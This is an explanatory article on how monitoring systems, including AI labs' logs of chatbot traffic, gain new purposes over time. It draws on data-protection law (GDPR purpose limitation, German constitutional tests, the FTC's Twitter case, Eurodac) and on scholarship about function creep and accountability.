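# Purpose stacking and scope drift in AI oversight: what happens when a monitoring system serves more than one aim

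## What it means for a monitoring system to have a purpose

A monitoring system, or monitor for short, records what people or AI models do, analyses the record and passes the results to someone who can act on them. Operators usually justify a monitor by naming one purpose for it. For example, investigators use a flight recorder to explain crashes, and a company logs chatbot conversations to catch people who misuse the chatbot. But the record can be used for other things. Once it exists, other people find uses for it, and the monitor may come to serve aims that nobody mentioned when the public, or the people being monitored, accepted it.

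OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, keeps a log of this kind. Its developer documentation describes "abuse monitoring logs" of traffic through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. The logs may hold prompts, the models' responses and the outputs of classifiers (programs that sort text, for instance into harmless and suspect). By default the company keeps them for up to 30 days, to enforce its usage policies and limit harmful uses. A product team could read the same text to learn where the models fail customers, although OpenAI has promised since March 2023 not to train or improve models on API data unless the customer opts in. A security team could use it to trace an intruder. In May 2025, at the request of news publishers suing the company, a federal magistrate judge in New York, Ona T. Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it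 would otherwise delete, including those of conversations that users had asked it to erase (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

### The parts of a monitor

*Monitoring and Intervention* (Johnson, Tucker and Wang, 2017) presents a small formal model of what very different monitoring practices have in common. An entity *e* with characteristics *χ* behaves in some way. The monitor tests that behaviour for an attribute *P* and reaches a judgement *j*, which may be true or false, a probability, or a traffic-light colour. It then outputs the record (*e*, *χ*, *P*, *j*), and monitoring in the strict sense ends there. Intervention comes next and is a rule of the form "if *tc* then *act*". If the judgement meets the trigger condition *tc*, the action *act* changes the entity's characteristics and through them, perhaps, its behaviour. In the paper's case study, the electronic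 tagging of offenders, *e* is the offender, *P* might be "at home during curfew hours", and a judgement of "false" might trigger stricter conditions.

In this model, the purpose is the choice of *P*, *tc* and *act*. An operator can change any of them without changing the rest.

The model's record holds a judgement about behaviour, whereas OpenAI's logs can hold the customer's actual words. Someone with access to that text can later test it for a new attribute, while someone with only the judgements is limited to the questions the operator has already asked. Storage and access should therefore count as parts of their own, which gives a monitor five parts, and its purpose can change at any of them.

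- Collection is what the monitor takes in. In 2000 police on the Danish island of Bornholm began gathering cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles at burglary scenes and sending the DNA profiles to a national database, as Bøge and Lauritsen recount in *Reassembling surveillance creep* (2017). Parliament had set the database up for homicide, sexual assault and other serious crimes. The database was the same as before; the material going into it was new.
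- Storage is how long the record lasts, and in what form. Wang's order left OpenAI's collection alone and stopped only the deletion. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company put the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could enter, and its duty to keep retaining new data ended on 26 September 2025.
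- Analysis is the set of questions somebody asks of the record. A gate system that controls who may enter company grounds already holds what an employer needs to track attendance, an example from Kornweitz's essay *Change as a trace of dominant norms*.
- Access is who may look, and on what grounds. Police who search the number-plate data of Flock Safety, an American camera company, must log a purpose for each search. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that the entries are often so vague that audits of them are ineffective.
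- Action is what someone does with a result. An Irish hospice reviewed camera footage to find out who had carved terrorism-related graffiti into a tearoom table, and the footage showed a worker taking unauthorised breaks. The camera, the recording and the viewing all served the graffiti inquiry, yet the employer now had evidence for a staff matter. The dispute that followed, which the Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects' data and GDPR* describes, went as far as the Court of Appeal.

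Readers can infer little about the other four parts from a promise about one. For example, a company can truthfully announce that it collects nothing new while it doubles the number of people who may search what it already has.

### Secondary use, scope drift and purpose stacking

Secondary use means any use of monitoring data, even a single one, for an aim other than the one that justified collecting it. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs to the newspapers suing it for copyright infringement, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). People had typed those conversations to get answers from a chatbot, so searching them for signs of infringement is a secondary use.

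Scope drift is the gradual widening of what a monitor collects, whom it covers or what its results may be used for. Purpose stacking means that one monitor serves several aims at once. "Purpose stacking" is a descriptive label with no established use in law or surveillance research, and it does not imply that the practice is good or bad. A monitor can serve several aims from its first day without drifting, and a monitor with a single aim can drift by covering more and more people.

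It is normal for a monitoring system to have several purposes. The sociologist David Lyon's definition of surveillance, which Au (2021) adopts in a report on AI-assisted surveillance products, includes more than one, describing attention to personal details "for purposes of influence, management, protection or direction". *Set out your reasons for using surveillance*, guidance from England's care regulator, CQC, last updated in May 2026, tells care providers that they may have more than one purpose and should consider each separately. It also warns that they cannot later use information gathered for one purpose for a "completely different" one. Whether a new purpose is too different depends on what data-protection lawyers call the compatibility test.

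Some monitoring systems are planned with several purposes, and people sometimes mistake this for drift. *Digital identity architectures* (2023), a comparison of national identity schemes, treats surveillance in Mexico as a clear intention from the beginning. Mexico made biometrics mandatory in 2012, citing bureaucratic inefficiency and personal safety. In Pakistan, officials linked an existing identity system to criminal databases, which the paper counts as an expansion beyond the original use. Wisman's *Purpose and Function Creep by Design* (2013) deliberately blurs this distinction by asking whether European Union policy on internet-connected devices amounted to building in the later surveillance uses from the start. Even when a second purpose is planned, people can refuse it only if the operator tells them about it while they still have a choice.

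The Danish DNA database is an example of unplanned drift. The law did not let police register people charged with burglary, but it did let them register unidentified profiles from any crime scene, and a newer laboratory technique could extract a profile from the saliva on a bottle. The Bornholm police used both to investigate burglaries. Early in 2001 a suspect's sample matched four stored profiles, and prosecutors eventually charged the man with 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method, and police in Copenhagen adapted it to raids on hashish markets. By 2004 the unidentified profiles from burglaries greatly outnumbered all other profiles in the database combined. In 2005, several years after the practice began, Parliament changed the law to let police register people charged with burglary, drug dealing and most other crimes that carry prison sentences.

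Bøge and Lauritsen decline to call this bad, as does Dekkers (2019) in *Mobility, control and technology in border areas*, which covers a Dutch case. Border police introduced a camera system in August 2012 to select vehicles for immigration checks near the Belgian and German borders, and since 28 January 2016 they have been able to use it for crime control too. Dekkers writes that using a technology for a different purpose is neither good nor bad in itself, though it may have unintended consequences. That seems right. The method solved some of the burglaries on Bornholm, so any objection to drift has to rest on more than the fact that the use is new.

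### What the idea of function creep adds

Surveillance scholars and lawyers call objectionable changes in a system's purpose "function creep". Hundreds of publications a year use the term, but according to the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops in *The concept of function creep* (2021), nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Most writers describe it as a gradual expansion of what a system does, which Koops argues doesn't explain why anyone should object. Koops instead defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...".

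In this definition of function creep, "transformative" means that the change is one of kind. The Danish police database changed in kind when it came to hold mostly traces from burglaries, whereas registering ten times as many murder suspects would only have made it larger. "Imperceptibly" means that people mistake the transformation for an ordinary next step. "Contestable" follows from the other two, since people have not yet had the chance to argue over a change of kind they haven't recognised. Koops also uses this point to separate function creep from innovation. Both may alter a system deeply, but function creep is worrying partly because those involved have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change needs discussion.

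This reading does not require secrecy. The Bornholm police publicised their first catch, and the national police followed the case. But until 2005, Denmark had not decided whether it wanted a DNA database for burglary.

A monitoring system's purpose can expand without any change to its technology. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which discusses a scheme for tracing AI agents to their owners in China, gives the example of an authority that may trace an agent only in cases of serious crime but might over time extend tracing to administrative infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. Requiring legal process for every trace helps only while the list of admissible legal grounds stays short. If the list grows, so does tracing, and the paper concludes that no protocol can prevent this.

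Kornweitz, an AI ethics researcher writing for the AI Now Institute, objects to the whole framing of function creep. Kornweitz argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so function creep is how these systems normally work, and calling it creep wrongly implies that somebody had the system under control. The essay also describes a case that Koops's definition does not cover. When the United Nations World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from the government because they might now appear to be supplying data to American agencies. The Programme said that Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data, but the possibility of a new use was enough to put people at risk.

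The first half of this objection is weaker than it sounds, because a change can be common and still go unacknowledged. If repurposing is routine, that is a reason to look for it routinely. The harder point is that Koops's definition relies on a system's "proper" activity, which someone has to define. For a private monitor, that is usually the operator. OpenAI keeps its logs to "mitigate harmful uses of AI", a phrase that could cover a great deal. The more broadly an operator words the purpose, the fewer later uses will count as departures from it. The wording then constrains the operator only if someone else can challenge it.

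### Accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gives "accountability" a deliberately narrow meaning. It is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor must answer, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The relationship runs in three steps:

1. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
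2. The forum can question the actor, both about the information and about whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. The forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

It is enough that the actor could face consequences, and these can come from a body other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone but can report findings to a parliament that can. Publishing information does not qualify on its own, because transparency does not guarantee that any particular body will examine what the actor has published. The purpose logs for number-plate searches fail at the first step, because a vague entry does not explain the search.

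Wang's two-page order shows the whole sequence. OpenAI had explained its deletions by citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. The judge had asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the data, and wanted to know "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". The consequence was the duty to preserve. But the conduct at issue was the destruction of possible evidence in a copyright case. Nobody in that exchange asked whether OpenAI monitors its customers fairly, or whether the monitoring catches misuse. An operator may therefore answer thoroughly to a forum for one aspect of a log without answering to any forum for another.

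A forum also needs a standard for judging conduct. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability involves "formulating and applying normative standards for assessing conduct". For a monitor, much of that standard comes from its stated purpose. Once the purpose is stated, a regulator or customer can ask whether the log served it and whether anyone used the log for something else.

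Checking an operator also requires records, often about people. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) applied Bovens's model to algorithmic systems and surveyed 100 practitioners. They found that keeping records for accountability changes the work it documents, and that some employees resist it. A log of who searched a surveillance database, kept so that auditors can catch snooping, also records what each employee did all day. By the definition above, this log is a monitor, with a purpose of its own that can drift.

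### What AI labs monitor

The companies that develop the most capable AI models monitor customer traffic (the prompts and responses that pass through their products), their own staff, the AI agents that carry out tasks inside the company, and models still in training. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30-day data retention from business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Customers can negotiate their contracts or leave, and employees can turn to labour law. Agents and models in training have no comparable way to challenge the purpose of the records kept on them, so people with a reason to question that purpose have to do it.

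## How the law ties collected data to a stated purpose

In Europe and many other places, people can invoke the legal principle of purpose limitation to object when an operator finds a new use for the data it holds on them. Under this principle, an operator may collect personal data (information about an identifiable person) only for purposes it has specified, and may not then use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. The fullest official account is still *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) by the Article 29 Working Party, which was the joint advisory body of the European Union's national data-protection authorities until 2018. The Working Party valued the principle partly because it limits "mission creep".

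### From data banks to the GDPR

The idea dates from the first computerised data banks. In 1973 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a resolution against using information in private companies' data banks for new purposes without "appropriate authorisation". Under a looser 1974 resolution on government data banks, officials could change the purpose if a law, a competent authority or an amendment to the data bank's own rules allowed it.

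The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted non-binding privacy guidelines in 1980. Under these guidelines, an organisation should specify its purpose by the time it collects data, and specify any new purpose each time the purpose changes. The new purpose should not be incompatible with the old one unless the person consents or the law authorises the change.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the principle constitutional weight in its census judgment of 15 December 1983. The government had planned to use census answers both to compile statistics and to correct local authorities' registers of residents. The court allowed the statistical use. It accepted that nobody can fix a narrow purpose for census statistics in advance, as long as officials who make decisions about individuals cannot see the answers. But it struck down the comparison with the registers, which would have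 exposed people to consequences they could not foresee when they filled in the form. It based this on a right it called informational self-determination, a person's authority to decide, in principle, who may disclose and use their data.

The EU put purpose limitation into a directive in 1995 and then into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR contains the principle, and Article 6(4) contains the test for new uses. The European Commission's 2012 draft of Article 6(4) would have let an operator use data for an incompatible purpose whenever it had a new legal ground. The Working Party asked legislators to delete that paragraph and adopt a list of factors for judging compatibility, and the final text includes a similar list. Consent can still authorise an incompatible use, as can a law that is necessary and proportionate for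 protecting certain public interests.

### Specifying the purpose

Under the GDPR, the "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and it must have specified, explicit and legitimate purposes for doing so. According to the Article 29 Working Party, a purpose is specified if it is precise enough to show what the controller may do and which safeguards it needs. It is explicit if the controller states it clearly and hides nothing. It is legitimate only if it complies with the law as a whole, including discrimination law, so disclosing an unlawful purpose does not make it legitimate.

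A controller may have several purposes from the start, so purpose stacking is legal, but the Working Party wanted controllers to satisfy the rules on relevance, accuracy and retention separately for each purpose. If a company keeps chat logs for 30 days to catch misuse and billing records for several years, it cannot use the billing period to justify keeping the chats longer. The Working Party also warned controllers against naming one broad purpose to cover activities only remotely related to it. If a controller's actual purpose differs from the one it announced, the actual purpose determines what data is necessary and relevant.

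According to the Working Party, vague labels such as "marketing purposes", "future research" and "IT-security purposes" usually do not count as a specified purpose unless the controller adds detail.

"Safety" is at least as broad as "IT-security". At an AI lab it can mean stopping a customer from writing malware, noticing that a user is suicidal, studying whether a model deceives people, or collecting evidence for a regulator. Each needs different data, kept for a different length of time and seen by different staff. By the Working Party's reasoning, a lab that gives "safety" as its only purpose has probably not specified one. It would do better to state which harms it looks for, how it looks for them and what may follow. For example, it could say that classifiers scan conversations for attempts to build weapons or malware, that reviewers read the flagged ones, and that the company may suspend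 the account.

Labs can fairly reply that new kinds of misuse appear all the time and that a detailed list helps attackers. But a lab can name a category of harm without publishing its detection rules, and it can add categories later. Adding a category may require the lab to run the compatibility test for data it already holds.

### Testing a new use

The GDPR does not require a new use to be the same as the old one, or even closely related. It only forbids incompatible uses, and the controller has to judge each case. The Working Party set out four factors:

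- The relationship between the old and new purposes. A use that the original purpose already implied, or that follows from it as a logical next step, counts as close.
- The context of collection and what people could reasonably expect. This includes the balance of power between the two sides, and whether people had any real choice about handing over the data.
- The nature of the data and the impact on people. Health data call for more caution than a delivery address, and the impact can include distress as well as money or a job.
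- The safeguards. Pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), aggregation, fresh notice and a chance to opt out can partly make up for weakness elsewhere.

Article 6(4) turns these into five by separating the nature of the data from the consequences of the new use. It assigns no weights.

A controller who compares each new use of data only with the previous one could move far from the original purpose without ever failing the "logical next step" test. Koops's definition of function creep centers on changes like these, which people mistake for ordinary next steps. The wording of the GDPR guards against this by always comparing the new use with the purpose for which the controller first collected the data, but that helps only if somebody still has a record of that purpose.

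The EU's Court of Justice applied the test in October 2022, in *Digi* (case C-77/21). After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed the data of some 322,000 people through a flaw in the company's website and told Digi. The Hungarian data-protection authority fined the company 100 million forints, about €248,000.

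The court held that copying customer data to run tests and fix errors can be compatible with the purpose of serving those customers, since errors in a subscriber database can disrupt the service they pay for. It left the final assessment to the Hungarian court, but held that Digi could not keep the copy longer than the testing required. An operator can therefore reuse data for a compatible purpose and still break the law by keeping it too long.

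### One misuse log, four new uses

Suppose that a lab offers a chatbot to the public in Europe. It stores every prompt and response for 30 days with a classifier's score, and its privacy notice gives the purpose as detecting attempts to get help with weapons, malware or fraud. For any further use, the lab would go through these steps:

1. Decide whether the use really falls outside the stated purpose. If it doesn't, there is nothing to test.
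2. Check whether consent or a specific law authorises it, or whether it counts as archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, which Article 5(1)(b) treats favourably if safeguards are in place.
3. Otherwise, weigh the factors.
4. If the use passes, tell people about the new purpose before starting, and take only the data it needs for only as long as it needs them. If the use fails, ask for consent or give it up.

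Engineers might first want to use the log to improve the misuse classifier. This is so close to the original purpose that the lab could argue the test doesn't apply, and *Digi* supports the use if it does. A user who knows that software scans conversations for malware would hardly be surprised that engineers correct its mistakes. The conversations may be intimate, but training a classifier on them doesn't lead to any decision about the people who wrote them, and better accuracy means fewer false flags for others. The lab could remove names and use only the flagged conversations and a sample of the rest. This use would probably pass, though the training set still needs an end date. The result would be less certain if the engineers were teaching the classifier to recognise something new, such as copyright infringement.

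Usage statistics are easier to justify. Under the GDPR, statistical use is not incompatible with the original purpose if the controller applies safeguards, and the Article 29 Working Party read "statistical" widely enough to include commercial analysis. It required "functional separation", meaning that nobody may use the data to make decisions about the individuals in them. The German court made the same distinction in 1983. A count of coding questions by country meets this condition, but a list of the heaviest users for the sales team doesn't, because the sales team will act on each name. For that list, the lab would have to weigh the compatibility factors and would probably fail the test.

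Training a general model on the log is much harder to justify, and is probably not permitted without consent. Catching fraud and building a better product are different aims, and users who accepted the first have no reason to expect the second. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, sex lives and politics, all of which the GDPR specially protects. A model can also memorise passages and reproduce them for other users, and the lab cannot easily remove a conversation from a trained model after 30 days as it can from a log. Filtering and pseudonymisation reduce these risks, but the purposes remain just as different.

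The lab could have avoided the problem by listing model training as a purpose from the start. Training would then not be a secondary use, so the compatibility test would not apply. The lab would still need a legal basis for the training, and it would have to tell users, who could object or go elsewhere. The test therefore mainly constrains operators who add a purpose later. A company that expects to want the data for other uses has a strong incentive to list as many purposes as it can at the start, and the only limit on this is the duty to specify purposes properly.

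Finally, suppose that the lab's own staff use the chatbot at work, and a manager searches the log and finds an employee using it to apply for other jobs. The Working Party's opinion includes a similar example, in which a company puts up a security camera at its entrance and the footage shows that the receptionist keeps leaving the desk to chat. The Working Party thought that using the footage to check the receptionist's work was probably incompatible, given the unrelated purpose, the imbalance of power and the threat of discipline. The Irish hospice case ended the same way: in 2022 the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the hospice had acted unlawfully in using its footage for discipline. The manager's search should fail too. But if the employee had been using the chatbot to write malware, discipline would be one way of acting on the purpose the lab had announced, and the answer could change.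 (Workplace law adds its own conditions.)

All four results are predictions that the lab itself would make, and it needs nobody's approval before it starts. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the lab to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a regulator can ask for its reasoning, but by then the lab has already used the data.

### Could the operator have collected the data afresh?

German constitutional law has a different test for the police and intelligence services. In April 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled on a statute that let the Federal Criminal Police Office bug homes and search computers remotely to prevent terrorism. To decide when officers could reuse what they had gathered, the court distinguished two situations.

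If the same authority continues with the same task, to protect the same interests, it may generally use the data as a lead without new grounds for suspicion. If the purpose changes, the new use must protect interests, or help to solve crimes, serious enough that the constitution would allow officers to collect the data again for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. German lawyers call this test the hypothetical re-collection of data. Officers don't have to show the same immediate danger as for the original surveillance, and a concrete lead is normally enough. For material from bugged homes and remote computer searches, the court also required the danger to be as serious as it would have to be for new surveillance of that kind.

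This test addresses one problem more directly than the GDPR factors do. Intrusive surveillance is lawful only for grave reasons, but if officers could reuse its results for minor offences, they would in effect have the power to bug homes over minor offences. The test prevents this by allowing reuse only if officers could have collected the data afresh for the new purpose. It is also easier to apply than a list of unweighted factors.

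The test does not bind private companies, but it is useful to apply to them. A lab almost certainly could not lawfully read all of its employees' chatbot conversations to find out who is job-hunting, so it shouldn't get the same information from its misuse log. It could probably collect conversations to count how many concern coding, with safeguards. The test is less helpful for model training, because a lab that gave proper notice might well be allowed to collect new conversations for training, but the people in the old log never received that notice. The GDPR protects them better here because it takes their expectations into account.

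### When an AI provider becomes a controller

A lab that runs a consumer chatbot decides what data to collect and why, so it is the controller. But when a hospital builds an appointment service on a lab's model, the hospital normally decides the purpose and is responsible for it. The lab is then a "processor", which handles the data on the hospital's instructions.

But a lab that scans the hospital's traffic for misuse is usually enforcing its own usage policy. It writes the policy, picks the classifiers, sets the retention period and decides whom to suspend. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing in breach of the regulation counts as a controller for that processing. Regulators look at who actually makes these decisions, so a contract that calls the lab a processor is not decisive.

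The lab can counter that processors must keep their systems secure, and that a customer can instruct its processor to look for abuse as part of the service. This argument is convincing where the monitoring protects the customer and the customer could turn it off, but less so where the provider insists on monitoring for its own reasons, as with Anthropic's condition that business users of certain models accept 30 days of retention.

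As a controller, the lab needs its own legal basis, must inform the people in the log and answer their requests to see or erase their data. The hospital's patients gave their details to book an appointment, so passing those details to a second controller that wants to catch misuse is a further use. The hospital also has to consider whether that use is compatible with the original purpose.

### The American approach

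The United States has no general federal purpose-limitation law for companies, but it has partial equivalents. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies may share records for new purposes, and California requires businesses to keep their use of personal information proportionate to the purpose of collection or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Elsewhere, enforcement usually falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In privacy cases, the deceptive practice is often a company's failure to keep a promise it made to consumers.

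In 2022, the Department of Justice sued Twitter on the FTC's behalf for using contact details collected for security to target advertising. Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, for example by sending login codes. Between May 2013 and September 2019, it also let advertisers match those details against their own lists. More than 140 million users gave Twitter a number or address after it told them the information was for security. Twitter agreed to pay $150 million.

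The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it could fine Twitter because a 2011 order already barred the company from misleading people about how it protected their information. If Twitter had written "security and advertising" on the form in 2013, the FTC would have had little basis for claiming deception. A European regulator could still have asked whether Twitter was entitled to combine the two purposes and whether people had a real choice.

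This makes public commitments important for AI labs. OpenAI's promise not to train on API data unless customers opt in is the sort of statement the FTC can enforce. The agency has fewer grounds to act against a company that has made no promises. In January 2024, FTC staff warned companies that sell access to AI models that they could break the law by using customer data for undisclosed purposes, including training. In February, they warned against quietly rewriting privacy terms to permit such uses after the fact.

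### What purpose limitation leaves out

The GDPR covers only personal data. Purpose limitation no longer applies once a controller has anonymised a data set so thoroughly that nobody can reasonably identify the people in it. Chat logs are hard to anonymise to this standard because removing names leaves people's descriptions of themselves. Some of what labs monitor contains no personal data to begin with. A transcript of an AI agent rewriting test code, or of a model solving practice problems in training, may not mention anyone, in which case the GDPR does not restrict how the lab reuses it.

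These rules are harder to apply to trained models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant, which regulators must judge case by case. A model that meets this standard can be used for purposes that would have been unlawful for its training data. American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled its users, delete face-recognition models built from their pictures. The order was a remedy for that deception and did not set a general rule on how models may be used.

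The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want to close this gap. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), they propose requiring anyone who trains a model to state its purpose, and limiting its use to that purpose whether or not it contains personal data. They are concerned about the power a model can give over people who were never in its training data. Suppose that patients agree to let researchers train a model that recognises signs of mental illness. The researchers publish it without any patient's details, and an insurer or employer then uses it on applicants. The patients' privacy is intact, but the insurer or employer can now guess at the health of applicants who may never have shared any health data.

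One objection to this proposal is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose to state, and a lab that wrote "answering questions in text" would have limited nothing. Another is that regulators have little chance of seeing what people do with a model once its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make it work). The rule could also prevent good uses, such as a lab lending its misuse classifier to a smaller company. Finally, it partly duplicates the EU's AI Act, which already regulates many systems by their intended purpose. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider.

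The last objection is only partly right, because the AI Act allows a change of purpose for most uses, though it attaches duties to the change. The first objection is serious for a model like the one behind ChatGPT but much less so for narrow models, which are what monitors mostly run on. The maker of a classifier trained to recognise requests for malware can state its purpose in a sentence, and rating the honesty of job applicants would clearly fall outside that purpose. The proposal therefore seems more workable for the models inside monitoring systems than for the general models those systems monitor.

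### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering changes to these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after ambassadors had failed to agree on a text, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In December the Swedish business federation reported, in Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, that work in Parliament had paused because of a split within the EPP, its largest group. For now, the GDPR's rules on further processing are unchanged.

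The Commission wanted archiving, research and statistics to count as compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)", so that controllers could skip the factors for those purposes. *Assessment of the first draft*, by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, found that an early Council compromise had removed those words and added a requirement of "appropriate safeguards". EDRi thought the compatibility test would therefore still apply, but worried that controllers would cite generic security measures instead of showing that the two purposes were compatible. The Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's talks, kept revising the text, producing five compromise versions between January and June alone, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

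Since the GDPR already favours research and statistics, the definition of research may matter more than the wording of the exemption. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) points out that no EU law currently defines scientific research in its operative provisions. The Commission proposed adding a definition to the GDPR, but EDRi feared that companies would describe commercial AI development as research to escape purpose limitation. The early compromise dropped the definition, but it later returned. In its November 2026 *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe, an association that works on research policy, welcomed the Council's progress on the definition and asked that research be defined by its methods, regardless of its expected contribution to innovation. Under a definition like that, a lab would have a reasonable claim to be doing research if it studied its misuse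 logs and published the results, and a weaker claim if it used the logs to improve its next product.

The Commission also proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which would have exempted more data sets from purpose limitation. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected this change and kept the existing definition, adding standards for pseudonymisation. Rijo describes the resulting definition as "relative", meaning that the same file can be personal data for a company that can identify the people in it but not for one that can't. If that reading prevails, a lab could give a pseudonymised log to an outside researcher who can't identify the people in it, and purpose limitation would not apply to that researcher.

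The most disputed change concerns AI. The campaign group noyb, founded by the privacy lawyer Max Schrems, argues that the Council's new Article 88bis would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, including data that people entered decades ago. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation". White describes the same part of the text more mildly, as clarifying the lawful ground for processing and the need for safeguards. Even if noyb is right, a legitimate interest is only a legal basis, and the Working Party held that a compatible purpose is a separate requirement. A lab that wanted to train on an old misuse log would still have to pass the compatibility test, unless the final law relaxes that test too.

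The Omnibus would allow some use of sensitive data, such as health data, in developing AI. One draft from the first half of 2026 excluded data collected through prompts to chatbots from this exemption, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. If a company could not erase such data without disproportionate effort, for instance because it would have to re-engineer the model, it would have to protect the data against "any processing for other purposes".

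## How monitoring systems acquire new purposes

### Why reuse is cheap

Purpose limitation requires operators to justify incompatible uses of data, but they always have a financial reason to look for new uses. Once an operator has paid to set up a monitor, each further use takes little more than the time to run a search, and whoever runs the search gets the full benefit. The loss of privacy, the false matches and the risk of abuse fall mostly on the people recorded, who usually have no say.

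Suppose a city spends $1 million on cameras to find stolen cars, and an officer later wants to use the footage to settle a noise complaint. The search costs the police $5 in staff time, and settling the complaint is worth $20 to them, so the officer runs it. If the drivers whose movements the search exposes would together pay $50 to prevent it, the city as a whole is worse off. In general, a user gains from a search whenever its benefit *b* exceeds its cost *c*, but the search is worthwhile overall only if *b* exceeds *c* + *h*, where *h* is the harm to the people recorded. The city would never have bought the cameras for noise complaints alone, so nobody weighed that harm when the council approved them.

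Lilly Irani, who studies the politics of technology at the University of California, San Diego, writes in a commentary for Voice of San Diego that storing data costs money, so companies look for further uses of the data to cover the expense. For example, Twitter already held the phone numbers that users had supplied for security, and letting advertisers match them cost it little.

Low cost is also the best argument for reuse. If a second use does little harm, forbidding it wastes money and may force people to hand over the same information twice. Reuse can even be less intrusive than the alternative. In 2012 the European Commission proposed letting police search a central database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. It argued that officers who had to ask each country separately would see more people's data than they needed.

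### Legislators add users: Eurodac

Under the EU's Dublin rules, one country is responsible for each asylum claim. National authorities compare fingerprints in the Eurodac database to find out whether an applicant has already registered elsewhere. Eurodac's founding law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000), allowed them to process the data only to apply the Dublin rules. The system began operating in 2003.

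By November 2005 the European Commission was suggesting that security authorities could search the Eurodac database in well-defined cases, and in June 2007 justice and interior ministers asked for a proposal. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)254* (2012) recounts what followed. The Commission proposed police access in September 2009, but part of the proposal lapsed when the Lisbon Treaty changed the EU's law-making procedures. In October 2010 the Commission dropped police access so that the rest of the Eurodac reform could pass sooner. It restored police access in May 2012, saying that a "balanced deal" on the wider asylum package required it. It carried out no new impact assessment, relying on those from 2008 and 2009.

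The memorandum acknowledged that the police purposes were "not compatible" with the original one, and that Eurodac held data on people who in principle were not suspects. A law can still permit such a use, but Peter Hustinx, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, thought the Commission had not shown that this one was necessary. In the EDPS's *EURODAC* (2012), he objected to reusing data "just because" somebody had already collected it. His office also pointed out that police could use a crime-scene fingerprint to identify an asylum seeker but not most other people, since no similar database covers everyone else.

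In 2013 the EU adopted a law giving police access to Eurodac, and in 2024 it rewrote the law again. *The Transformation of Eurodac from an Asylum Tool into an Immigration Database* (Vavoula, 2024) describes most of the changes below.

| | 2000 law | 2013 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Applying the Dublin rules | The same, plus police searches | Ten listed purposes |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
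| Biometric data | Fingerprints | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and facial images |
| Storage for irregular border crossers | Two years | 18 months | Five years |
| People found staying illegally | Comparison only | Comparison only | Storage for five years |
| Security bodies with access | None | Police and Europol | Police, Europol and intelligence services |

The ten purposes include controlling irregular immigration, protecting children, producing statistics and supporting two other EU databases. The Commission had called police access incompatible with Eurodac's purpose, but *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) calls it "a further development to the original purpose".

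The new Eurodac system began operating on 12 June 2026, according to *New Eurodac enters operation* by eu-LISA, the agency that runs it. Vavoula warns that authorities may now use it to deport people who gave their fingerprints under the old rules and never heard about the new uses.

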